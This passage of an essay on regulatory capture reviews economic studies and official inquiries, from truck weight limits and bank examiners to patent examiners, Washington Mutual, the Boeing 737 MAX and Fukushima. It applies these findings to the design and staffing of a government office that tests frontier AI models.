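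However, pay is only one of the rewards Niskanen had in mind. A larger agency may bring its head more prestige, more influence or a better job afterwards, none of which appears in salary records. The pay studies are also weaker evidence against the later version of his theory, in which officials want spare money rather than a large budget, because they could not take that money as salary. To test that version, researchers would have to find out the least the agency's work could have cost.

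The assumption that officials want to expand their agencies is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it is not enough to show that every public agency will end up far too large.

### What carries over to an AI testing office

None of these studies covered people like those who test frontier models for a government. A government testing office has a small staff with rare skills, and AI companies would pay most of them far more. The Danish and Zambian results give some reason to expect public-spirited recruits. An engineer who could earn $600,000 a year at an AI company would accept $180,000 from the office only if something else about the job were worth $420,000 a year to her.

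Someone who takes a government job over a $600,000 private one may want to prevent disasters, or she may want experience that would let her ask an AI company for a higher salary a few years later. The Danish students were choosing a first career, so their answers are weak evidence about people who plan to use a public job as a step towards a private one. Low pay can also attract people who could not get the $600,000 job.

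Raising the salary to $300,000 would bring in engineers who value the rest of the job less. The Danish results suggest that they would be slightly less honest on average. But in Denmark the people who chose public jobs remained the more honest group until public pay was well above private pay, and no government is likely to outbid the leading AI companies. The Zambian results suggest that better prospects can also greatly improve the work if the office then hires the ablest applicants. For most AI offices, having too few people who can find a dangerous ability in a model is probably a greater risk than having too many who care about money.

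The Indian results suggest that dishonest people may seek jobs that let them profit from dishonesty. An official who knows the test results of an unreleased model could make money by trading shares or selling the information to a rival, even in a country where officials rarely take bribes. If so, an AI office could attract more dishonest people than an ordinary Danish ministry does. Asking applicants about their ethics would do little to keep them out, judging by how poorly the nurses' answers predicted their absences. Limits on share ownership and a second team to repeat important tests would help more, because they reduce what a dishonest tester can gain.

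The average honesty of applicants also matters less in a small office. With 20 staff, the result may depend on one director or on the only two people who understand a particular test. If one of those two hides a finding, having hired from a slightly more honest pool offers little protection.

The budget studies found only weak links between growth and pay across the civil service, but the links may be stronger in a new office, where an increase from 20 staff to 100 would turn several testers into managers. We should expect its officials to ask for that increase. The request might be justified as well as self-interested, though, and legislators can refuse it. Even if the office wasted half its money, the loss would be small compared with the harm from missing a serious danger. Budget maximization is a more serious objection to a state AI project that spends billions on computing power, since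 each budget increase there could pay for a larger and possibly more dangerous model.

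## Statistical studies of who gains from regulation and how regulators' careers affect them

Officials' decisions are easier to study than their honesty or ambition, because governments have kept records of prices, licences, inspections and lawsuits for decades. Economists have used these records to find out who gains from a rule, and whether regulators who later work for industry are more lenient than their colleagues.

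### Truck weights and barbers' licences

Stigler's 1971 article, which argues that industries acquire regulation, also contains two early tests of the idea. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Stigler expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where the railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. His equation for each state was

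weight limit = a + b(trucks per 1,000 farm population) + c(average railway haul) + d(share of highways with a good surface)

All three coefficients had the expected sign and were statistically significant. But a legislature that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on stronger roads, and might allow them where farmers needed them. The railway result is better evidence for Stigler's theory, though hauls tend to be longest in large, thinly populated states, which may have had other reasons to allow heavy trucks.

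His most convincing evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Road damage doesn't explain the difference, because a truck does the same damage however many stations it serves.

Stigler then looked at when each state first licensed various occupations, including barbers, embalmers and veterinarians. He expected large occupations to win licensing earlier because they have more votes, and occupations concentrated in cities to do so because they are easier to organise. When he pooled the occupations, he found that a state where all the members lived in large cities would have licensed them about 12 years earlier than a state where none did. The size of the occupation made no detectable difference. When he analysed each occupation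 separately, more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and many of those had the opposite sign to the one he predicted. Stigler admitted that the results were not robust and thought crude data might be the reason. For example, he used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had begun licensing them by 1910.

Organised customers may have delayed licensing. Veterinarians work mainly for livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. This fits the theory, but we would also expect it if legislators listened to the people who would pay the higher fees.

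### Electricity prices and a coding error

Neither test measured how regulation affected customers. Stigler and his colleague Claire Friedland had tried to measure this for electricity in 1962. In an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993), Peltzman recalls that economists at the time took it almost for granted that regulators kept electricity prices well below what a monopoly would charge, although nobody had checked.

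About a third of the states had not begun to regulate electricity companies by 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s. They allowed for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the use of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices in the two groups differed by less than 5%, and the difference was statistically weak. The result surprised economists and led many to measure the effects of other kinds of regulation.

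Stigler and Friedland got the size of the difference wrong because they entered regulated states in their calculation as 10 instead of 1 and used common logarithms instead of natural ones. If regulation lowers prices by 25%, the common logarithm of the price falls by about 0.125. Entering regulated states as 10 reduces the estimate to a tenth of that, or 0.0125, which looks like a price fall of about 1% if it is read as a natural logarithm. Peltzman repeated the work on the original data with the correct coding and estimated that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The result was still too imprecise to rule out chance, but the data had not shown that regulation was useless either.

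By the time Peltzman found the mistake, economists had changed their minds about regulation for other reasons too. A 1972 survey by the economist William Jordan found that regulation had little effect on industries that would have been monopolies anyway, such as electricity, but raised prices in industries that would have been competitive, such as transport. Jordan concluded that regulators protected producers. His finding about electricity looks much weaker with the error corrected. Even so, Knowledge Problem's later *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* concludes that state regulation did not encourage investment, because its vulnerability to capture apparently outweighed the protection it gave investors against unfair treatment by regulators.

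The transport findings are more relevant to AI because several companies already compete to sell frontier models. Regulation could therefore reduce that competition, whereas an electricity regulator might have had none to reduce.

### Airlines inside and outside the Board's control

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes between American states and kept out new trunk airlines. It had no authority over flights within a single state, so airlines that flew only inside California or Texas could charge less without its permission.

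In 1975 a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy compared the two systems. A passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco, but $38.89 to fly the 339 miles from Chicago to Minneapolis, a route under the Board's control. The large airlines replied that better weather and heavier traffic made flying cheaper in California. These advantages probably explain part of the gap, but hardly a fare twice as high, and fares within Texas were also low.

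The airlines did not keep all of the extra money. They could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals and by flying half-empty planes. Much of what passengers lost was therefore wasted instead of reaching shareholders, as we would expect from Tullock's account of rent-seeking.

The history of the Civil Aeronautics Board fits the theory of capture well, except for how it ended. In 1978 Congress passed a law to deregulate the airlines, although most airlines opposed it, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. If the industry had acquired the Board for its own benefit, it should have been able to keep the Board open. The ending also doesn't fit the theory that officials try to maximize their agencies' budgets, because Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Board from 1977, had campaigned for deregulation and begun to loosen controls on fares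 and routes before Congress acted.

Defenders of the theory can answer that wasteful competition had left the airlines with little profit to protect, so they had less reason to fight deregulation. Peltzman's model also allows politicians to side with consumers when the balance of support changes. But we can't use either answer to predict when an industry will lose. The case shows that even a badly captured regulator can be abolished, though passengers had by then paid for 40 years to protect established airlines.

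### Who pays for complying with rules

A rule can also help large firms that did not ask for it. In May 2018 the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They found that a week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained a larger share.

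The concentration index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so it can rise even if no supplier wins a customer. Suppose one supplier has 40 of 100 contracts and six others have ten each. If each of the six falls to 7.5 contracts while the largest keeps its 40, the index rises by about 22%. The largest supplier now has 47% of a smaller market but has not yet earned anything extra, though having weaker rivals may help it later.

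The overall effect had also disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the field that regulators watched most closely. The study still suggests that advocates of AI rules can strengthen the leading companies by accident, especially if customers are unsure what a rule requires and choose the supplier they think least likely to get them into trouble. It isn't evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Johnson and his colleagues did not study who shaped the law.

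*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, uses records of the jobs people did at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on complying with government rules. The share averaged 1.34%. It was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. This complicates the earlier licence example, which assumed that every developer pays the same fixed cost, so small firms suffer most.

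Large firms can spread the cost of a compliance department over more staff. Small firms may be exempt from many rules, or may ignore them because inspectors seldom visit. Medium-sized developers might therefore have the strongest complaint about AI rules, since they are too big for an exemption but much smaller than the leaders. These estimates cover only wages at existing firms, so they leave out companies that were never founded because a licence would have cost too much.

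### Two views of the revolving door

Other economists have followed the careers of the officials who enforce such rules. The usual fear, called the "quid pro quo" hypothesis, is that an official will be lenient towards a company in the hope of a job there. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's model, with a future job as the reward for silence.

The opposite view is that companies hire former regulators for their knowledge. An ambitious official would then learn the rules thoroughly and enforce them hard, because winning difficult cases shows employers her skill. Researchers call this the "human capital" or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis. But officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules also have a reason to make the rules complicated.

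Both hypotheses assume that officials are thinking about their next job. They differ over what employers want, which may vary among banks, law firms and AI developers.

### Bank examiners who took turns

Comparing a strict regulator with a lenient one is normally difficult because they supervise different firms. Banks in the United States can even choose their supervisor to some extent, so a risky bank may pick a lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners alternated every 12 or 18 months in inspecting many state-chartered banks. The schedule was fixed in advance, so a bank could not arrange for a lenient examiner when it was in trouble.

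Examiners gave each bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5. In inspections from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, although both rated the same banks under the same rules. State examiners were also more likely to improve a rating, which partly undid the federal downgrades. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal examiner was in charge, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

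The leniency appears to have been harmful. Banks whose state ratings were unusually generous compared with their federal ones were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap raised that likelihood by about 40%. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Congressional investigators partly blamed inconsistent supervision for the 2008 collapse of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history.

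Agarwal and colleagues compared states to find out why their examiners were lenient. The local economy had the strongest influence. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, state examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones, perhaps because they wanted to protect local jobs and loans. States that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were stricter. Leniency was unrelated to general measures of corruption in a state.

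States whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were less lenient, which seems to be the opposite of what people usually fear from the revolving door. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that those states had more skilled examiners, whom banks wanted to hire. But if skilled examiners are stricter in general and kinder to one bank that might employ them, a comparison of whole states will mostly pick up the strictness and could miss the favouritism.

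The evidence about why state examiners are more lenient is weaker than the evidence that they are, because the law rotated examiners on a fixed schedule but did not assign corruption or unemployment to states that way. The rotation also covered only banks already rated 1 or 2, so the comparison starts with banks in fairly good condition. And a federal examiner who is stricter than a state one may still be too lenient.

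Three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, studied careers directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using the online career profiles of 34,064 people who had worked for a US banking regulator. Slightly more regulators left for private jobs in places and years with more severe orders against banks, and many more people joined the agencies. The economists reasoned that if banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators would leave when enforcement was severe.

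This evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple exchange of leniency for jobs, but it does not rule one out. When regulation becomes strict, banks need people who can deal with regulators, and a bank could still choose the official who had treated it best. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot exclude favours on a smaller scale.

Their figures on staff turnover may be more worrying for an AI office. About 88% of people who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who joined two decades later. People with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. A regulator that keeps losing its best-educated staff may be weak even if none of them has done anyone a favour.

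### Prosecutors and the firms that hire them

Individual decisions are easier to study at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because court records name the lawyers on each case. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms, 11% had left for other employers and 58% were still at the SEC.

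The lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and otherwise did about as well. If they had been currying favour, they should have won smaller penalties, sent fewer cases for criminal prosecution and charged fewer chief executives. The difference from their colleagues was clearest for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with joining an average firm, joining one more specialised than three quarters of the others was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

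These lawyers may simply have been better at their jobs. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for education, experience and how likely the lawyers were to leave, and the results hardly changed. They also point out that the public benefits from a tough prosecutor whether the toughness comes from talent or ambition.

However, lawyers bound for specialist firms were weaker enforcers on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. Such firms may value connections more than courtroom skill, so whether a prosecutor is rewarded for toughness or friendliness might depend on the firm.

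A larger gap is that the evidence omits cases that never reached court. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but did not charge, and a favour at that stage would be more valuable and harder to detect. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made this objection in The New York Times. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff that took place long before any lawsuit.

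*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied appointments of former regulators to such positions between 2001 and 2015. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the rest of the industry on the day it announced an appointment. For a bank worth $10 billion, that would be $60 million, so investors evidently expected more than an ordinary executive's work.

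Shive and Forster found that in the quarter after a firm hired someone from its own regulator, the part of its share price movements that did not follow the market was about 7.5% smaller than average, and the firm had less debt. They found no such change when the person came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. They also found little sign of the favours investors might have been expecting from the regulator, such as lower fines or fewer enforcement actions, in the two years before and after the appointment. They conclude that firms often hire former regulators because they need to reduce their risks, perhaps at the regulator's request.

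This finding is encouraging if it means that hiring a former regulator makes a bank safer. But the firms chose when to hire, and a bank that had already decided to become more cautious might appoint one as part of that plan. The enforcement records also covered only actions that agencies had made public, so Shive and Forster can rule out only flagrant trading of favours.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

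The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners later joined such firms, where a patent lawyer could start on as much as $160,000 a year, compared with roughly $75,000 to $104,000 for an examiner with two years' experience. Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions but mostly did so without checking them carefully.

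The patent office allocates applications roughly at random among the examiners in each technical field, so an examiner could not help a firm by choosing its best applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms and found that examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them. An examiner who normally granted 60 of every 100 applications would have granted about 68 to 71 of every 100 from that firm.

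Patent examiners who want to move to a law firm may not know which one will have a vacancy. If they are trying to please possible employers, they should also be lenient toward firms that never hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by looking at other firms with the same postcode as the one that hired the examiner, since people often choose jobs by location. Grant rates for those firms were 6.2% to 11% higher.

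The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners. Departing examiners were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. These findings make it less likely that the examiners simply admired certain firms, or that the firms hired them as a reward for decisions made for other reasons.

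Examiners granted more patents to their future employers, and those patents were also worse, with 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common though imperfect measure of quality. This could happen without any secret deal if examiners avoid annoying people they may one day work with.

### Limits on later employment

The obvious remedy is to restrict the jobs that officials can take after leaving government. Some federal restrictions apply only to employees whose basic salary exceeds a threshold, which gives officials who want those jobs a reason to stay just below it. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just under the threshold, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently gave up higher pay to keep their private job prospects.

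This shows that officials value those prospects, but not what they would do to protect them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimated the effects of abolishing all restrictions on officials' later jobs. According to a summary by the business school Drexel LeBow, this would increase leniency by almost 3% and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. Whether the public would gain depends on what the regulations achieve, since an unnecessary form and an essential safety test both count as compliance costs.

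Critics fear that such restrictions will deter talented people from joining the government. According to the same estimates, tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of federal workers by only 0.14%, or 2,800 people in a workforce of two million. That loss would hardly matter if it were spread evenly, but the people with the best private offers would probably be the most likely to stay away. An AI testing office that needs 20 rare specialists could lose half its candidates without noticeably changing the national figure.

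### Why the results conflict

The patent study found clear leniency towards future employers, while the studies of banking and securities regulation mostly found none. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports similar disagreement in the wider literature, with findings that vary by agency. The results may differ partly because the future employers wanted different things and partly because the researchers made different comparisons.

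| Officials | What a likely employer gains from leniency | Comparison | Link between private jobs and leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bank examiners | A bank gains if the examiner is inspecting it | Between states | Less leniency where more examiners moved into finance |
| SEC lawyers | A law firm gains if it is defending the case, but a strict SEC brings it clients | Between lawyers | Mostly less leniency, with exceptions |
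| Patent examiners | A law firm gains directly, since its client gets the patent | Between firms dealing with the same examiner | More leniency towards future and possible employers |

The comparison matters because favouring one firm can have little effect on an examiner's overall grant rate. Suppose an examiner decides 1,000 patent applications and normally grants 600 of them. If 50 of the applications come from her future employer and she grants 15% more of those than she otherwise would, her total rises from 600 to 604.5, less than 1%. A researcher comparing her overall record with her colleagues' would probably not notice the difference. The banking studies could have missed favouritism of this size, so they contradict the patent study less than they appear to.

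An AI testing office would resemble the patent office in several ways. A developer would gain directly from a lenient report on its model, few outsiders could check a tester's judgement, and private employers would pay much more than the office. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a tester would also have a good idea of who might hire her. But developers, unlike the firms that hire patent examiners, need people who can find dangerous flaws before customers do, so they may prefer to hire the most thorough testers.

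Both hypotheses could therefore be true of the same official. She might show her skill by searching hard for flaws, then spare the company embarrassment by describing them mildly in the official report. Her employer would learn about the danger without the public finding out. None of these studies could separate how hard officials searched from how fully they reported, because a bank rating or a patent decision records only what the official decided to write down.

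### What a study of AI evaluators would need

Prices, ratings and patent grants are common enough to study statistically, but the AI failures that people fear most would be rare, so useful records of them would accumulate too slowly. Suppose an independent testing office has a 1% chance each year of missing a disaster and a captured office has a 2% chance. Researchers would need about 2,300 years of records from each kind of office to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

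Researchers would have to study something more frequent. They could hide a known dangerous ability in a model and see whether an evaluator finds and reports it. Suppose evaluators with no interest in an industry job report 60% of these abilities and those hoping for one report 51%, a gap similar in relative size to the one at the patent office. Researchers would need about 470 trials with each group to detect this gap. In an office with 20 evaluators, that would be 47 trials each, though the true number would be higher because one person's results are not independent.

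The evaluators must not know which models are in the study. They must also believe that each model comes from a company that might hire them, since otherwise they would have no prospective employer to favour. This would require the developers' cooperation, and a developer that suspected its own former contacts of favouritism might not want to help prove it.

For real models, the office could assign evaluators by lot and have a second team repeat some of the tests. A government office and a private auditor could also take turns testing the same developer's models, as the bank examiners did. The office would need to keep the published report, each evaluator's original notes, and a record of tests that were proposed but never run. Without that record, a study of AI evaluators would miss those tests and have the same kind of gap as the study of SEC lawyers.

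Researchers would also need to know the evaluators' shareholdings, job applications and rejected offers, because an evaluator may be lenient towards a company that never hires her. Few people will volunteer this information after leaving, so the office would have to require them to disclose it from the day they join, and let outside researchers use it without publishing names.

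## Official inquiries into failed regulators, and regulators that kept their distance

Statistics can show that officials treated one firm more leniently than another, but rarely why. Official inquiries are more likely to establish what a regulator knew, what the firm asked for and who decided to give way. Three of the most detailed inquiries concern an American savings bank, an airliner and a Japanese nuclear power station.

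### Washington Mutual and the regulator it paid

Washington Mutual (WaMu) had about $300 billion in assets. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 after a wave of savings bank failures. In 2005 WaMu began shifting from ordinary mortgages to riskier ones. Nearly half of its lending from 2003 to 2007 consisted of "option ARMs", which let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed and add the rest to their debt. WaMu expected these loans to be more than eight times as profitable as government-backed ones. It accepted borrowers' word about their income for 73% of its option ARMs. When house prices fell, the loans went bad, and OTS closed the bank in September 2008.

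*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011) counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners identified at WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. OTS asked for improvements but did little else, and its staff did not even discuss enforcement among themselves until 2008. *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (2010), by the Treasury's inspector general, compared what the examiners reported with the overall rating they gave the bank, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

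| Period | What OTS reported | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Checks on home loan borrowers less than satisfactory | 2 |
| 2005 | Still less than satisfactory, with many breaches of the bank's own policy | 2 |
| 2006–2007 | Home lending somewhat better, subprime lending less than satisfactory | 2 |
| February 2008 | Large losses | 3 |
| September 2008 | Bank running out of cash | 4 |

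Examiners told Thorson's staff that they could hardly have lowered the rating while WaMu was making money and its borrowers were repaying. But under the agency's own handbook, profits and a lack of recent losses did not excuse risky lending. Most accusations of capture rely on the accuser's idea of the public interest, but in this case the regulator had written the standard.

A shortage of staff does not explain much of OTS's failure. OTS spent 17,285 hours examining WaMu in 2003 and more than 31,000 in 2007, roughly the work of eight full-time examiners and then fifteen. Fifteen may still have been too few for such a large bank, and one examiner complained of lacking the resources to prove that its practices were risky. But more examiners would mostly have found more problems that the agency would not have corrected. Ignorance explains a little more. In 2005 WaMu's own investigators found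 false information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another, but nobody told OTS.

The suspicion that attracted most attention was about money, because OTS was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and WaMu paid about $30 million a year, nearly 15% of the total. WaMu could also have switched regulators by changing its legal form, as Countrywide, another huge mortgage lender, did in March 2007 when it moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to OTS.

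The evidence that fees influenced OTS is thin, and the subcommittee offers them only as a possible motive. WaMu's former chief risk officer speculated about whether the agency could have survived without the bank. In May 2007 the director of OTS, John Reich, cancelled lunch with a colleague because he needed to have lunch with the chief executive of WaMu, which he called "my largest constituent". Reich told the Senate that he had picked up the word "constituent" while working in Congress.

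There is better evidence that WaMu received special treatment, whatever the reason. OTS kept its own records of whether other banks had corrected their problems, but at WaMu it relied on the bank's records, and Thorson's staff could not tell from them whether WaMu had resolved a number of the findings. In July 2008 Reich wrote to WaMu's chief executive that OTS almost always imposed a written agreement on banks with a rating of 3, and that outsiders would probably be surprised that WaMu did not have one. Reich apologised twice for telling him by email. OTS then agreed to WaMu's request to remove a requirement for a consultant to review its board, although OTS examiners had criticised the board for years.

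But IndyMac, a bank about a tenth of WaMu's size, also kept high ratings from OTS until shortly before it failed in 2008, and OTS's reliance on fees from its largest bank cannot explain that. Like OTS, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) accepted WaMu's rating until 2008 because the losses had not yet appeared, though the FDIC did not depend on examination fees. Profits during the boom seem to have reassured both regulators despite their different incentives. The FDIC did try to look more closely in April 2007, when it asked to read WaMu's loan files, but OTS refused.

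The clearest case of influence concerns guidelines that the federal banking regulators issued together in October 2006. Banks were to check that borrowers could afford the full payments on a loan, not just the low initial ones. During drafting, OTS used WaMu data to argue for looser terms, though it did not get everything it wanted. According to WaMu's notes of a meeting days after the guidelines took effect, OTS told the bank that they were flexible because they mostly said "should" and not "must". WaMu calculated that full compliance could cut its option ARM lending by a third, and in March 2007 its chief risk officer advised waiting until regulators or bad publicity forced a change. That May, when an OTS official in Washington objected to loans made without proof of income, a senior manager warned colleagues not to treat the official's views as agency policy.

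This episode comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. OTS moved away from a stated public interest and towards what the bank wanted, and the bank's own efforts plausibly caused part of the move. The years without enforcement were a much larger failure, but they don't come close to that standard, because nothing suggests that WaMu had to ask for them. WaMu's chief risk officer from 2006 thought that OTS simply believed in self-regulation. Moss and Carpenter discuss this possibility as "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's view of the world and sincerely think that they serve the public by helping it. Commentary such as *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) described the agency's record as regulatory capture without distinguishing the bank's influence from the officials' own beliefs.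 The distinction matters for reform because a ban on gifts or later industry jobs would not have changed what these officials believed.

Senator Tom Coburn, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, suggested that investors would have been better off with no OTS at all, because its apparent approval reassured them. If he was right, this was strong capture. Investors put another $7 billion into WaMu in April 2008, two months after OTS had lowered its rating, but such ratings are confidential and the agency's first enforcement step was not public either. New Century, a large subprime lender with no bank regulator, made similar loans and collapsed in 2007, so WaMu would probably have lent just as badly without OTS. Coburn's argument therefore depends entirely on the harm done by false reassurance. An AI office could do the same kind of harm by certifying models, and would do less if it published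 its raw findings instead.

Congress responded by merging OTS into the OCC, which had to take over the agency's work by July 2011, according to the trade publication HousingWire. Banks could no longer play these two regulators off against each other. But the OCC is also funded by fees, and it had never taken public enforcement action against Countrywide. If four AI developers paid for a testing office in equal shares, each would supply 25% of its income, a far larger share than WaMu supplied to OTS. This dependence would be most dangerous if a developer could move its money to a different tester.

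### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an American airliner before the plane can carry passengers. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the government while the company pays them.

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its best-selling 737. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS took its readings from one of two sensors on the outside of the plane, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. The FAA certified the new model, the 737 MAX, in March 2017.

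On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had developed the same fault the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was wrong and told the crew which switches to use. In March 2019 a similar fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

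The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the aircraft's crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight, which it attributes to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the causes the report identifies. The last term refers to the divided loyalties of Boeing employees who checked the company's work for the FAA.

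There is strong documentary evidence that Boeing concealed information about MCAS from the FAA. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that if the company presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had good reason to avoid that because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that when Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, some FAA test pilots heard of the change but key certification engineers did not. When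 Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

This is stronger proof of intent and action by the company than anything in the WaMu case. But a regulator can be deceived without being captured, because capture implies that officials gave in to the company. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) lists deception by the company and errors by the government as separate causes.

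The best evidence that FAA officials gave way to Boeing concerns the 737 MAX's rudder cables. FAA specialists worried that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cables, and wanted Boeing to protect them better. Boeing said a redesign was impractical, and FAA managers sided with Boeing. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* also lists managers' readiness to overrule technical staff as a main finding. The committee's case for capture is therefore strongest on a weakness unrelated to the two crashes. The evidence on MCAS itself points more towards concealment by Boeing and a system of delegation that made concealment easy.

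Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the FAA's behaviour after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. If blame avoidance fully explained how regulators behave, fear of blame should have made officials cautious at this point. Managers may have thought that the warning would be enough, and grounding an American company's best-selling plane would have been a very visible decision.

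Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. If so, the fault lay partly in the rules, which Congress had helped to make. Congress had repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law signed about three weeks before the first crash. Aircraft manufacturers had lobbied for that law, so political orders and industry pressure are not really separate explanations here. A regulator may also have good reason to delegate without being captured. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that when an industry is very complex, a regulator who relies on the industry's knowledge may serve the public better than one who bans the product or ignores it.

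The other rival explanation is poor maintenance and inexperienced crews. A mechanic had fitted the Lion Air plane with a badly repaired sensor the day before it crashed, and the previous crew did not write down how they had saved the plane. But the Lion Air captain had flown more than 5,100 hours on 737s. And although an airline's mistakes may explain why a sensor failed, they don't explain why a regulator had approved a plane that one failed sensor could bring down.

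In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for companies that pressure them. An AI office that relies on developers' own test results would need similar safeguards. Testers would have to be free to report directly to the government, and the office would need to see failed tests as well as the final summary.

### Fukushima and a regulator inside the ministry of industry

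Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated nuclear power stations, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded its emergency generators. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of less than six metres. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

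Japan's parliament appointed ten people from outside the government to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that they held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture". Official inquiries rarely use that term about their own country's government.

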